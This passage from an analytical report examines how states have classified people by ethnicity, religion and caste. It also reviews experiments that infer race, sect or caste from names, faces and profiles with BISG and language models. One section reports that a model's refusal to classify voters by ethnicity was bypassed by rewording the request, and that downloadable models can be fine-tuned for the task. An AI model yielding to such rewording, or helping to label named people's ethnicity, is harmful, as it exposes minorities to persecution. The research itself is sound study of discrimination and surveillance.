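Kenya's categories have a similar history. The 1948 census counted 47 tribes, using categories from earlier tax and labour registers and from the returns of district officers, some of whom knew their districts better than others. The 1962 census report admitted that the grouping was often "somewhat arbitrary". Kenyans still commonly say that the country has 42 tribes, a number that Balaton-Chrimes and Cooley trace to the 1969 census. They note that most Kenyans do not know where it came from.

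#### Nationality in Soviet passports

The Soviet Union introduced internal passports at the end of 1932, with a line for ethnic "nationality". At first, people declared their own. In 1938 the security police ordered officials to assign it by the parents' nationality instead, partly to stop people of German, Polish or other foreign descent from registering as Russians. A child whose parents had different nationalities chose between the two at sixteen and normally could not change the entry afterwards.

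The Soviet census continued to ask people what nationality they considered themselves. A man who spoke only Russian and felt Russian, but whose parents were both Jewish, could therefore be recorded as Russian in the census and Jewish in his passport. The passport mattered more because universities and employers could see it.

*Racial Politics without the Concept of Race* (Weitz 2002) argues that although the Soviet state rejected the ideology of race, between 1937 and 1953 it treated some nationalities as if every member inherited the same unchangeable traits. In those years it deported whole peoples, including Koreans, Volga Germans, Chechens and Crimean Tatars. The passport rule fits this argument, but when the state emptied whole districts, it hardly needed passports to find most of the inhabitants.

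#### Race under South Africa's 1950 Act

South Africa's Population Registration Act of 1950 created a register that assigned every resident to a race. The main groups were White, Coloured and Native (later Bantu, then Black), and the government divided Coloured people into subgroups, one of which was Indian. Officials took most people's first classification from the 1951 census, so answers collected for statistics became part of named individual records. This classification determined where a person could live, whom they could marry, which school they could attend and whether they could vote.

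The original definitions relied on appearance and reputation. A white person was someone who obviously looked white or was generally accepted as white, unless that person was generally accepted as Coloured. A Native was someone who belonged, or was generally thought to belong, to an African "race or tribe", and everyone else was Coloured.

People could object to their own classification or to a neighbour's. A board heard the case, and its decision could be appealed to the courts. Officials examined the person's skin and hair, sometimes pushing a pencil into the hair to see whether it fell out, and asked about the person's friends, relatives and habits. Being seen with darker relatives was therefore risky for people near a boundary between categories.

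According to figures the government gave parliament, officials reclassified more than 1,000 people in 1985. They moved 702 from Coloured to White and 19 from White to Coloured, but nobody between Black and White. The procedure corrected individual entries without weakening the system, since every applicant had to argue within its categories.

Sandra Laing's case shows that the entry could change even when the person had not. Her parents were both officially white, but her school expelled her in 1966, when she was ten, because of her appearance, and officials reclassified her as Coloured. In 1967 parliament changed the law to give more weight to descent, and she was classified as white again. As an adult she had children with a black man and applied to be reclassified as Coloured so that she could live with them legally.

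### People whose religion has no entry

A list of permitted categories can exclude people even when no official judges their appearance. Egypt recognises only Islam, Christianity and Judaism. Bahá'ís used to carry paper identity cards on which a clerk had left the religion blank or written something else. When the interior ministry moved to computerised cards, the software accepted only the three recognised religions. Bahá'ís then had to choose between a false entry and no card, and without a card they had trouble working, studying, opening a bank account or proving who they were to the police.

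A court ruled in April 2006 that the state had to record Bahá'ís' religion, but the Supreme Administrative Court reversed the decision that December. Bahá'ís then made a smaller request, to leave the field empty, and in 2009 they won the right to a dash. The dash spared them a false entry, but an official who sees it can usually guess that the holder is Bahá'í. The state still did not recognise Bahá'í marriages.

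Pakistan has an official category for Ahmadis, but most reject it because they consider themselves Muslims. A 1974 constitutional amendment defined them as non-Muslims, and a 1984 ordinance made it a crime for them to call themselves Muslims. To register as a Muslim for an identity card or passport, an applicant has to sign a declaration that the founder of the Ahmadi movement was an impostor. Ahmadis who refuse to sign can register only as non-Muslims.

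The state also keeps Ahmadi voters on a separate electoral roll, and many Ahmadis have refused to vote on those terms. Anyone who obtains the roll has a list of Ahmadis' names and addresses. The 2023 census counted about 160,000 Ahmadis, well below the community's own estimates, probably because many avoid telling officials they are Ahmadi.

A model trained on Egypt's official records could never predict "Bahá'í", while one trained on Pakistan's could learn to predict "Ahmadi" quite well, which might be worse for the people concerned.

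### Taking the label away

Lieberman and Singh predicted in 2012 that a deeply established category would stay important for some time after a state stopped using it, and fade only over the longer term. Experience in several countries since then appears to support the prediction that such categories persist, but it is harder to judge whether they eventually fade.

South Africa repealed the Population Registration Act in June 1991. The repeal stopped officials from classifying newborns and new immigrants, but existing entries stayed in the register until the constitutional change of 1994. The census still uses the categories Black African, Coloured, Indian or Asian, and White, although people now classify themselves, and in 2022 nearly everyone picked one of the four.

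Employers also need the categories to report under the Employment Equity Act of 1998, which aims to undo the effects of apartheid. If a worker refuses to state a race, the employer may rely on existing or historical records, so an apartheid classification can still determine how that worker is counted. But the classifications no longer restrict where people may live, a much larger change than the survival of the four names might suggest.

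Rwanda went further after the 1994 genocide. Besides taking ethnicity off identity cards, the government stopped counting it in the census, a policy that Balaton-Chrimes and Cooley describe as "ethnic amnesia". It also passed broad laws against "divisionism" and "genocide ideology", which critics say it uses to silence opponents. Removing the label makes it much harder for a stranger at a roadblock to sort people by ethnicity. But it also leaves no official figures to test the complaint that Tutsi hold a disproportionate share of senior posts, and anyone who raises it publicly takes a legal risk. Rwanda has not had another genocide, but the same party has ruled since 1994, so the country's stability could have many causes besides the change to identity cards.

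FindLaw's *Can Ethnic Hatred Be Eliminated by Eliminating Ethnicity* raises a different objection to such policies, that people may have a right to identify with their group. Russia faced a version of this objection in 1997, when it dropped nationality from its internal passport. Tatarstan, a republic with a large Tatar population, stopped issuing the new passports for a time in protest. Many Tatars feared that without the entry, Moscow could more easily ignore them as a people.

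In Greece, members of the religious majority defended the religion entry on identity cards. In May 2000 the data protection authority ruled that cards should no longer include it. The Orthodox Church held mass rallies and said it had collected three million signatures for a referendum on making the entry voluntary. The government refused to hold one, and in 2001 the country's highest administrative court held that even a voluntary entry would be unconstitutional. If most people chose to print "Orthodox", a blank space would single out everyone else.

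The change has lasted, but it applied only to the card. In 2019 the European Court of Human Rights ruled against Greece because parents who wanted to exempt their children from religious education had to declare that the children were not Orthodox Christians.

Some states use language as a proxy for ethnicity instead of asking about it directly. Mauritius dropped "communal identity" from its census in the 1980s to encourage national unity, but kept questions on language, including ancestral language. Balaton-Chrimes and Cooley point out that the answers still identify most of the population of Indian origin. Namibia replaced apartheid's racial categories with language.

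### What counting is good for

An employer who turns down one Catholic applicant can nearly always give a reason other than religion. If the same employer turns down most of 500 qualified Catholics and hires most of the equally qualified Protestants, such reasons become harder to believe. This kind of discrimination often shows up only as a pattern across many decisions, and nobody can see the pattern without knowing which applicants were Catholic. A government that refuses to collect such data may prevent some abuses of its own, but it also makes discrimination by others harder to detect.

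#### Who gets a face scan in South Wales

Police in South Wales use a phone app to check faces. The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO (2025), calls this "operator initiated" facial recognition because an officer decides whom to check. The campaign group Big Brother Watch said data from the trial showed officers scanning a disproportionate number of people from ethnic minorities.

Nobody can make or test such a claim without figures on ethnicity. In an invented example, minority people account for 20% of those whose faces a police force scans, 5% of residents and 10% of arrests. Their scan rate is then nearly five times everyone else's per resident, but a little over twice everyone else's per arrest.

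Neither comparison would settle whether officers discriminated. Police work mostly in town centres, where the people on the street may differ considerably from the residents of the whole force area. Arrests are also a questionable benchmark, because if officers arrest too many minority people, the comparison makes the scans look fairer than they are. But a force with gaps that large would still owe the public an explanation, and without ethnic data nobody would know to ask for one. For this purpose, an ascribed category may even be more useful than a declared one, since an officer choosing a stranger to scan can act only on perceived ethnicity.

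#### Northern Ireland and France

Northern Ireland has probably gone furthest in counting people by community to promote equality. In 1971 Catholic men there were about two and a half times as likely as Protestant men to be unemployed. A 1989 law required public bodies, and private employers with more than ten full-time staff, to record whether their workers came from the Protestant or the Catholic community. Employers send the totals to the equality regulator every year and must review every three years whether both communities have fair access to jobs.

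The question is about background, not belief, so an atheist from a Catholic family counts as Catholic. If a worker does not answer, the employer can infer the community from other information, such as the primary school the worker attended. The category is then an inferred one, though a personnel officer works it out by hand. Employers must tell workers how they have classified them, and improperly disclosing an individual's classification is a criminal offence.

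Catholics made up about 35% of the monitored workforce in 1990 and about half by the early 2020s, not counting people whose background was unknown. The law does not explain all of the rise, because the Catholic share of the working-age population also grew, more Catholics went to university, and the armed conflict ended. Monitoring certainly allowed each firm and its regulator to see the makeup of the firm's workforce. It also covered hundreds of thousands of named workers for over thirty years without becoming a known tool of persecution, which is some evidence that strict rules can work under a government that wants them to.

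The French republic does not, in principle, distinguish between citizens by origin. Its law prohibits most processing of data on race and ethnicity, and in 2007 the Constitutional Council ruled that studies of diversity could not rest on ethnic origin or race. Researchers may still use "objective" data such as a person's birthplace or former nationality, and some surveys ask about parents' birthplaces. These data identify immigrants and their children fairly well, but they do not identify the grandchildren, whom an employer or police officer may still see as Arab or black.

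Researchers have found other ways to detect discrimination. For a 2009 study, Fabien Jobard and René Lévy had observers watch more than 500 police stops around two Paris railway stations and note the apparent ethnicity of each person stopped. The observers also recorded some 37,000 passers-by, who were a much better benchmark than the residents of a whole region. Officers stopped black people about six times as often as white people, and people of Arab appearance between seven and eight times as often. In an experiment on hiring, Claire Adida, David Laitin and Marie-Anne Valfort sent French employers matched applications from two fictitious women of Senegalese background. The one with a Catholic profile got replies from 21% of employers, and the one with a Muslim profile from 8%.

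Researchers can therefore prove discrimination without official ethnic data, but these studies are expensive and cover a few places at one time. They can show that French employers discriminate, whereas Northern Irish monitoring can help identify which employer to investigate.

#### India counts caste again

Independent India stopped counting most castes because its officials saw the practice as a colonial method of dividing people. It kept counting the Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes, the groups with the strongest claim to reserved jobs, university places and seats in parliament. Reservations later spread to the "Other Backward Classes", a large set of middle and lower castes, but India has been allocating public jobs to them using population figures from 1931, the date of their last full published count.

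In April 2025 India's government agreed to count every caste in the next census, and most of the country is due to answer in February 2027. A 2011 survey let people state their caste freely and produced about 4.6 million different names, compared with 4,147 castes in 1931. Many were misspellings, clan names or surnames, and the government never published the caste results. This time officials will have to decide which names belong together, and each decision could affect somebody's claim to a job.

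In Bihar, a caste count has already been used to justify larger quotas. The state published a caste survey in 2023 showing that the backward classes made up 63% of the population. Within weeks, its legislature raised caste-based reservations from 50% to 65% of public jobs and college places, but a court struck down the increase in 2024. Supporters of counting can reply that the inequality existed before the survey and that the old figures did not show it. Both sides have a point, and the colonial petitions suggest that the new census will strengthen caste organisations whether or not it makes society fairer.

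### A statistic and a label

To learn that a police force scans too many minority people, an analyst needs to know how many it scanned, but not who they were. A label on an identity card or in a population register reveals whether a particular person belongs to a minority, usually to any official who has that person's name.

A statistical technique called randomised response makes the difference easy to see. Suppose each person in a survey secretly tosses a coin. If it lands heads, they answer truthfully whether they belong to a minority. If it lands tails, they toss again and answer "yes" for heads and "no" for tails, whatever the truth. If *s* is the minority's share of the population, the expected share of "yes" answers is

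*y* = ½*s* + ¼

and therefore *s* = 2*y* − ½. If 30% say "yes", the minority makes up about 10% of the population. Yet only one in four of the people who said "yes" belongs to it. The survey gives a good estimate for the group and a poor label for any individual. The price is a larger sample, because the coin tosses add noise.

Errors also have different effects in statistics and in files on named people. If some Catholics tick "Protestant" and about as many Protestants tick "Catholic", the totals hardly change. In a named file, each of those mistakes stays on that person's record, as Sandra Laing's did. In a voluntary survey, people can also change their answer from one year to the next, or refuse to give one. Refusals can bias the figures if one group distrusts the government more than another, but the statistician has to deal with that, not the person who refused.

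Few useful statistics are anonymous from the start. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, the Office for National Statistics found that black men in England and Wales were dying of the disease at about four times the rate of white men of the same age. Death certificates did not record ethnicity, so the office had to link them to individual answers from the 2011 census. Northern Irish employers also hold named records. So would a developer who used ethnic data to check an AI system for bias, which EU law allows under certain conditions.

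The protection in these cases comes from keeping the category apart from the files officials use to make decisions, restricting who can link the two, and deleting names after the analysis. Deletion is the strongest protection, since a later government can change the rules on access but cannot recover deleted names. Tables for small areas also need care, because one that shows a single minority household in a village effectively identifies it. India's caste count will depend mostly on the Census Act's ban on disclosure, since answering is compulsory and enumerators record caste alongside the name. In South Africa, the government had already turned a census into a race register by the time people filled in their forms in 1951.

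## Accuracy experiments: inferring ethnicity and religion from names

Much of the research on inferring ethnicity from names aims to detect discrimination. US lenders often know a borrower's name and address but not their race, so a regulator who suspects bias has to estimate race. Greengard and Gelman (2023), in *An improved BISG for inferring race from surname and geolocation*, mention a $98 million settlement over racially biased lending that the US government reached with Ally Financial, based partly on such estimates. Researchers test these methods on voter files, because several southern states ask people their race when they register. These tests are also good evidence of what a government could infer from a list of names.

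### How BISG combines a name with a place

The RAND Corporation, a research institute, developed BISG in 2009. The method starts from a Census Bureau table that gives the racial makeup of the people with each common surname. The version of the table used in *Can We Trust Race Prediction?* (2023) has 162,254 surnames and covers 90% of the US population. BISG then adjusts for where the person lives. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, gives

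P(group | surname, place) ∝ P(group | surname) × P(place | group, surname)

The last term is the share of group members with that surname who live in the place. Census tables do not contain this figure, so BISG uses P(place | group) instead, the share of the whole group that lives there.

Adding a person's address to their surname can reverse how they are classified. Suppose that 60% of the people with a certain surname belong to group A and 40% to group B, and that 0.1% of A and 0.4% of B live in a certain district. Out of 10,000 people with the surname, 6,000 belong to A, and about 6 of them live in the district. The other 4,000 belong to B, and about 16 of them live there. So a resident with this surname has a 27% chance (6 in 22) of belonging to A and a 73% chance of belonging to B.

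The 0.4% is the share of group B that lives in the district, which is easy to confuse with the share of the district that belongs to B. If A had 80 million members and B had 10 million, the district would contain 80,000 people from A and only 40,000 from B. The probability of belonging to B would still be 73%, because a much larger share of B than of A would have the surname.

BISG's substitution causes errors where surname and place are related within a group, as they often are. For example, Korean surnames are common in Fort Lee, New Jersey, but Asian surnames across the river in Manhattan are much more likely to be Chinese. To measure this error separately, Greengard and Gelman built a version of BISG from Florida's own voter file, so that every other input was exact. It still underestimated the number of Hispanic voters in 88% of counties, and by at least a quarter in nearly half of all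 counties. Their correction adds data on how common surnames are in each place. In a test on Florida voters in 2020, it cut the average error from 10% to 4%. A government with a population register would have such data for every resident.

### Language models against BISG

In January 2026, Dasanaike compared BISG with six language models on 10,000 voters each from Florida and North Carolina. Each sample had 2,500 white, Black, Hispanic and Asian voters each, so random guessing would get 25% right. The best model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, classified 83.8% of the Florida voters correctly, compared with 68.2% for BISG. The difference was largest for Black voters, of whom Gemini classified 81.7% correctly and BISG 48.8%.

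This comparison was unfair to BISG, which had only surnames and counties, while the language models also had first and middle names. Black and white Americans share many surnames, so first names help a great deal to distinguish them. Dasanaike's October follow-up adds first and middle names to BISG. With them, BISG's accuracy in Florida rises to 78.0% and its recall for Black voters to 67.0%. Gemini's lead shrinks from 15.6 to 5.8 percentage points overall, and from about 33 to 15 points for Black voters.

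| Method | Information used | Florida voters classified correctly |
|---|---|---:|
| BISG | Surname and county | 68.2% |
| BISG with first and middle names | Full name and county | 78.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Surname and county | 76.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Full name only | 82.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Full name and county | 83.8% |

The October figures are the right ones for comparing the methods. The fourth row may matter more to a state that wants to classify people. Gemini lost only one point when it had nothing except names, whereas BISG cannot work without an address. A state using Gemini could therefore classify people from the names on a membership list or a petition.

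North Carolina publishes its voter file online, so a model could have seen these voters' records in training and repeated their race. Dasanaike tested for this and found that the models kept their advantage over BISG on voter files from Alabama and South Carolina, which the states never post publicly. The models were also about as accurate on people who registered after training ended, and on made-up names. This is fairly strong evidence that they infer race from the names themselves.

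Accuracy in a balanced sample is a poor guide to accuracy in a real electorate. Argyle and Barber (2024), in *Misclassification and Bias in Predictions of Individual Ethnicity from Administrative Records*, ran BISG on the whole 2018 Florida voter file, with party registration as an extra input. The error rate was 15.1%, compared with 31.8% in the balanced sample, but 64.8% of the voters were white, and BISG is good at recognising white voters. A program that labelled everybody white would have been 64.8% accurate without identifying any minority voters.

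Some language models have a similar fault. In the October tests, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini labelled 91% of a balanced sample white when set to reason at length, and got only 33% of the sample right. With reasoning switched off, it got 73% right. Newer models were not reliably more accurate than older ones, so an operator who picked a model by its general reputation could get poor results without noticing.

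### What a name reveals

The American results are for four broad categories. In Lebanon, Dasanaike found much larger differences between religious sects. Gemini classified 64.3% of a balanced sample correctly in January, and 66.5% in Dasanaike's October version of the test:

| Sect | Share of voter roll | Recall, January | Recall, October |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Armenian Orthodox | 2.4% | 97.4% | 97.2% |
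| Shia | 29.9% | 86.4% | 85.8% |
| Maronite | 19.8% | 77.0% | 72.6% |
| Sunni | 27.1% | 76.8% | 77.4% |
| Druze | 5.5% | 55.2% | 55.4% |
| Greek Orthodox | 7.0% | 45.2% | 43.2% |
| Greek Catholic | 4.9% | 12.2% | 34.2% |

The January paper calls the last group Roman Catholic, a term that normally refers to a different church. If the model was given the same label, that may help explain why recall nearly tripled in the October paper, which calls the group Greek Catholic.

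Names carry different amounts of information about different groups. Armenian surnames are unlike other Lebanese surnames, and many Shia have first names with religious associations, such as Hussein or Ali. The smaller Christian sects share Arabic surnames with larger ones. If 70% of the people with a certain name are Maronite and 30% are Greek Catholic, the most accurate guess any model can make from the name alone is that all of them are Maronite. That guess is right 70% of the time and misclassifies all the Greek Catholics.

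A name can also indicate something slightly different from what the operator wants to know. *ℓBISG*, which combines lists of typical surnames with data on where groups live, gave some Lebanese voters a probability of about 98% of being Armenian Orthodox, but only 75% of them were. Most of the others were Armenian Catholics or Protestants, because the surnames show that someone is Armenian but not which church they belong to.

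Caste in India follows the same pattern. Dasanaike had Gemini sort people into the four official categories: Scheduled Castes, Scheduled Tribes, Other Backward Classes and everyone else. It classified 74.0% of landowners in Bihar and 57.0% of village heads in Rajasthan correctly. (The October figures are 75.3% and 57.7%.) Many Bihar surnames, such as Paswan and Dusadh, belong to particular castes, and Gemini correctly identified 97.3% of the Scheduled Caste landowners there. In Rajasthan, where surnames are less consistent markers of caste, it correctly identified 48.0% of Scheduled Caste village heads. Each sample had only 300 people, but the gap between the two states is too large to be due to chance.

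Some groups are almost impossible to identify from names. Indigenous people make up 2.4% of Costa Rica's population, but many have Spanish names, and Gemini's estimate was 0.2%.

A person's location can indicate their sect when their name doesn't. Gemini identified only about 55% of Druze from names and regions. *ℓBISG* used the sect makeup of 1,550 towns and villages, most of which are overwhelmingly of one sect. Its average precision, which summarises precision across all thresholds, was above 0.94 out of 1 for the Druze but 0.55 for Greek Catholics, who live scattered among larger sects.

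Lebanon has had no census since 1932, so the researchers took each locality's makeup from the voter roll. If a country had deleted religion from individual records, an operator could use old totals for each village instead. Totals can help even when they cover a broader group than the one an operator wants to identify. The researchers used the number of Asian residents in each county in the 1900 US census, along with lists of typical surnames, to estimate how many were Chinese and how many were Japanese. The estimated county shares had a correlation of 0.96 with the true shares.

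### Whom the methods miss

Argyle and Barber found that BISG labelled about a quarter of Florida's non-white voters as white, but only 7% of white voters as non-white. The error rate for Black voters rose with neighbourhood income. BISG misclassified around half of Black voters in census tracts with a median income of $50,000 to $60,000, and nearly all of those in the richest tracts.

The formula labels many well-off Black Americans as white because it relies on the address when a surname is common among both groups, as Brown and Johnson are, and most wealthy neighbourhoods are mostly white. The same thing happens to anyone who lives among people of another race and has a surname that both groups share. A researcher who relied on these labels would misjudge how income relates to race.

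Language models depend less on the address than BISG does. In January, Dasanaike found no statistically significant link between neighbourhood income and Gemini's errors for Black voters in North Carolina. But in the larger October study, the link was about half as strong as for BISG in three of the four states and no weaker in Florida. The language model brought no improvement for Hispanic voters, because those whose names resemble white Americans' names tend to live in richer neighbourhoods.

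Marriage causes another kind of error, because most married American women take their husband's surname. If he belongs to another group, the surname indicates his group. In *Gendered Misclassification from Surname-Based Race Imputation*, Dasanaike (2026) tested BISG with first names added on the records of more than 38 million voters in six states. The method correctly classified 64.8% of Asian men but 55.2% of Asian women, and 85.8% of Hispanic men but 79.0% of Hispanic women.

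North Carolina's voter files go back to 2005, so they include many women's earlier surnames. Dasanaike looked at women who had changed surnames and lived with a man of another race who shared their new surname. Using the earlier surname raised accuracy from 10.9% to 50.6% for Hispanic women and from 13.5% to 40.1% for Asian women.

In Lebanon, wives keep their own surnames, but the state moves their registration to their husband's home locality. *ℓBISG* correctly classified 88.6% of women who were on their own sect's electoral list, but only 29.4% of those on another sect's list. Using names alone correctly classified 52.0% of the women on another sect's list.

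These patterns suggest that a hostile government would first find people with traditional names who live among their own group. Those who had married outside it or moved to a mixed suburb would be harder to find, at least at first. But many states keep former surnames or parents' names on file, and could use them to correct many of the errors that marriage causes.

### Small minorities and false labels

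Wrongly flagging people outside a group lowers precision most when the group is small. The hypothetical classifier in the opening section had 90% recall and a 5% false-flag rate, but its precision for a 2% minority was only 27%. In a population of one million, it would label 18,000 people correctly and 49,000 wrongly. To reach 90% precision with the same recall, it could wrongly flag only about 0.2% of people outside the group.

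Real methods can have error rates that low, but they usually miss more members of the group as a result. Asian voters made up 2.0% of Florida's voter file in 2018. Argyle and Barber report that BISG missed 47.5% of them and wrongly labelled 0.8% of other voters Asian. Per million voters, that comes to 10,500 correct labels and about 7,800 wrong ones, a precision of roughly 57%. BISG wrongly flags few outsiders partly because it accounts for the size of each group, so it assigns people to a small group only on strong evidence.

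A plain list of names ignores group size, which can make the results much worse. For the 1900 census test, *ℓBISG* used a list of typical Chinese surnames produced by a language model. Only 0.4% of people who were not Asian had a surname on the list, but white Americans outnumbered Asian Americans by more than 300 to 1, so 81% of the people with a listed surname were not Asian. Some Cantonese surnames, such as Law and Hay, look the same as British or German ones when written in Latin letters.

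### Is a more accurate classifier safer?

Demanding accuracy is reasonable. A person wrongly assigned to a group may face whatever treatment the state has planned for that group, and may struggle to prove the mistake. A Sunni with a typically Shia name, for example, may have no document showing that he is not Shia. If the purpose is benign, such as offering health checks to a group at higher risk of a disease, members whom the classifier misses do not get the benefit. Testing accuracy separately for each group would at least reveal errors that a single overall figure hides.

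But accuracy is only a benefit if the use is acceptable. A perfect classifier would identify every member of a persecuted group and no one else. Raising recall for Black voters from 67.0% to 81.7% helps a researcher measure discrimination, but it would also help an official who wanted to remove Black voters from the roll find about 15 more of every 100. *Stop! In the Name of Flaws* (2024) treats the validity of linking names to social groups and the ethics of doing so as separate problems, and a system that passed every test of validity could still be unacceptable.

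An inaccurate system can still be dangerous. The hypothetical classifier with 27% precision would help a persecutor considerably. Police who stopped people at random would have to check 50, on average, to find one member of the minority, but fewer than four if they checked only people on the classifier's list. The 49,000 people wrongly listed would suffer, but a government that did not care about them would have little reason to improve the classifier.

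Officials can also check the list against another source, such as identity papers or informers. If this second check had the same error rates as the first and its mistakes were unrelated, it would reduce the 67,000 people flagged to 16,200 members and 2,450 outsiders, raising precision from 27% to 87%. The actual improvement would be smaller because the mistakes would often overlap. For example, someone whose name suggests the wrong group may also live in an area associated with that group.

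#### Benign uses need less than a label

Research on discrimination, which needs figures for groups and not labels for individuals, can work with probabilities, and it is usually more accurate if it does. *ℓBISG* shows why with a simple result for two groups, A and B. Suppose the true difference in some outcome, such as the rate of loan refusals, is *D*. If each person gets the most probable label, the measured difference is

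*D* × (1 − *e*A − *e*B)

where *e*A is the share of people labelled A who really belong to B, and *e*B is the share labelled B who really belong to A. With a true difference of 10 percentage points and error shares of 10% and 20%, the measured difference is only 7 points. (The result assumes that a person's name has no bearing on the outcome beyond their group and where they live.) Wrong labels therefore make discrimination look milder than it is.

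In Florida, assigning each voter their most probable race overstated the white share of the electorate by 5.8 percentage points, while averaging the probabilities understated it by only 1.4. A regulator could therefore allow estimates for groups but forbid agencies to attach an inferred category to a named person, with little loss to discrimination research. The rule would also have to cover probabilities in individual files, because an official who reads that someone is 97% likely to be Shia will probably treat that person as Shia.

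### Whether a supplier's refusal would stop it

An AI company could block its models from classifying people by ethnicity or religion. If the model runs on the company's own servers, this might cause some delay, and the company could notice a customer who submitted a voter roll. But refusals in the October tests depended heavily on the wording of the request. OpenAI's GPT-4o declined or gave an unusable answer for 1,842 of 2,000 voters with one wording, but gave a usable answer for all of them with another.

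Operators can also download a model and run it on their own computers, where the developer cannot see or stop them. Dasanaike tested 35 models on voters from four states. Thirty, including eleven downloadable ones, beat standard BISG in every state. The version of BISG that adds first and middle names was harder to beat. Without further training, no model with fewer than 100 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model, whose count roughly measures its size) beat it in any state.

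Further training closes much of the gap. It raised the accuracy of Qwen3-0.6B, a downloadable model with 0.6 billion parameters, from 7.3% to 75.7% on a sample of Florida voters, which is about as good as standard BISG on a similar sample. Models of this size run on ordinary consumer hardware and cost almost nothing per name, so they could be used on even very large populations. The same model did worse in Lebanon, where it reached 53.5% while Gemini reached 76.0% on the same voters. Refusal by the leading companies would therefore matter more for names in languages that small models handle poorly.

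A language model would matter least to a government that already has labelled records. BISG classified about 63% of Lebanese voters correctly when it used the sects recorded in the country's voter roll as labels. This was close to Gemini's result with the same regional information, and BISG did even better with smaller districts. A state with old identity card files or an earlier census that recorded names could classify people this way without a language model.

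## Accuracy experiments: faces, voices and behaviour

A person's face, phone calls, shopping account or search history, as well as their name, can indicate their ethnic or religious group. Street cameras record faces even when the people's names are unknown. Researchers have tested all of these inputs, but the results are harder to interpret than those for names because many of the tests lack a reliable record of each person's real ethnicity or religion.

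### Faces

The race labels on face photographs are usually annotators' judgements, whereas researchers can check a guess about a voter's race against the voter's own answer. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025), which labelled people in a large set of web images, therefore calls its categories "perceived" race or ethnicity. Its classifier matched the labels on 87.3% of 20,000 test images. The researchers excluded images with conflicting labels from the training data, so the classifier was not trained on the faces that people find hardest to classify.

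Accuracy in these tests therefore means agreement with strangers' impressions. If a man with four Algerian grandparents looks white to the annotators, a classifier that labels him white is scored as correct. Such a classifier may be enough for a police force that wants to stop people who look like members of a group, but it would be a poor way to apply a rule based on ancestry, like the Nuremberg Laws, or to find the followers of a religion.

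Human impressions are also unreliable for some groups. In *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (2026), people judged the race of computer-generated faces, which have no ancestry, only a race named in the prompt that produced them. Participants were less accurate for Middle Eastern, Latino and Indian faces than for the other groups.

Classifiers can be very accurate on data similar to their training data. In *Benchmarking Foundation Models for Zero-Shot Biometric Tasks* (2025), a simple classifier built on a general-purpose image model sorted photographs into four ethnic groups with 95.8% accuracy. The training and test photographs showed different people but came from the same collection.

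A classifier can have good overall accuracy but perform very poorly on people outside the main groups. *Bias Detection and Rotation-Robustness Mitigation in Vision-Language Models and Generative Image Models* (2026) reports on a classifier with an overall accuracy of 81.5%. It recognised 94.7% of Black faces, 90.4% of White, 83.7% of Asian and 70.7% of Indian faces, but only 13.6% of those in the category "Other". It assigned nearly everyone else in that category to the wrong group.

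General models that answer questions about images can make even larger errors. *Reliability Challenges in Diffusion Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that one such model, LaViDa-Dream, labelled 84% of Southeast Asian faces and 63% of Latino faces East Asian. It correctly labelled 25% of Indian faces, while LaViDa-LLaDA, which shares its training process but uses a different language model, correctly labelled 64%. An agency that switched from one to the other would assign many of the same people a different race. These are small research models, so the results are better evidence of unpredictability than of the technology's limits.

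#### Telling Uyghur, Tibetan and Korean faces apart

Some Chinese researchers have tried to distinguish ethnic groups within one country. In 2018 a team that included Wanquan Liu, of Australia's Curtin University, published a study of 300 students at Dalian Minzu University, a Chinese university for ethnic minorities. According to IPVM's *PRC Minority Ethnicity Recognition Research Targeted Uyghurs, Breached Ethical Standards*, 100 were Uyghur, 100 Tibetan and 100 Korean. The researchers photographed the students, all aged 18 to 22, from the front in ideal lighting. Using the most informative part of the face, which covered the eyes, nose and mouth, they identified a student's group with 78% accuracy.

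Random guessing would get 33%, so the faces carried some information. But the sample contained no Han Chinese, who make up more than 90% of China's population, so the experiment did not test the task that matters most to a police force, which is picking Uyghurs out of a mostly Han crowd. (IPVM reports that Chinese police use cameras that alert them to Uyghur-looking faces.) The students were also similar in age and education, and came from one campus.

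Critics objected to the study's purpose as well as its methods. Wiley, the publisher, defended it in 2019 as research on a technology, not on any application, and argued that facial recognition benefits from studying people who are not white. The second argument is a weak defence of this study, which found the facial regions it identified unsuitable for general face recognition. It is a reasonable argument for research on recognising individuals, since systems trained mostly on white faces can misidentify others. Needham, reporting for Reuters, also quotes the paper's claim of "great application potential in border control, customs check, and public security".

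Curtin University later found that Liu had obtained neither informed consent nor the required ethics approval, and asked Wiley to retract the paper. An approval letter from the Chinese university was dated two months after the authors submitted the study. The engineering publisher IEEE retracted another study that used the same face database, because the database no longer existed and the authors would not say whether the students had consented.

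Wiley did not go that far. The journal's *Correction to “Expression of Concern”* (2024) adds doubts about when the researchers took the photographs. They gave the year as 2014, but pictures from the same set had apparently appeared in a 2010 paper.

Consent and honest reporting of dates protect the students and the scientific record, but not the people whom a later user might sort with the method. A study with perfect consent forms could have produced the same classifier, so publishers' grounds for retracting papers do not settle whether anyone should do this research.

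#### A French platform: names and photographs together

France restricts official ethnic statistics, but researchers can still infer ethnicity from what people post online. Lambin and Palikot (2026), in *Fighting discrimination with reputation*, studied 224,749 drivers on BlaBlaCar, a site where drivers sell spare seats on long journeys. They collected public profiles with a web crawler between 2017 and 2019. They inferred an ethnicity for about 81% of drivers from lists of the origins of first names, and for 80% using commercial facial recognition software.

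These percentages measure coverage, not accuracy. The methods appendix reports no comparison with how drivers describe themselves. The face software had only four categories (white, black, Asian and Latino) and classified people of Arab origin as white. The photographs could therefore identify a black driver with a French name as a minority, but not a driver of Algerian descent called Thomas. Adding the photographs raised the minority share of the sample from 11% to 14%.

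Perceived ethnicity is the right category for this study, because passengers judge a driver's ethnicity from the name and photograph on the site. Minority drivers with five or fewer reviews earned 11.6% less than comparable drivers, and the gap fell to 3.3% among those with more than 15 reviews. The technique that produced this useful finding about discrimination would also let someone else compile a list of black and Arab drivers.

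### Voices: Germany's dialect software

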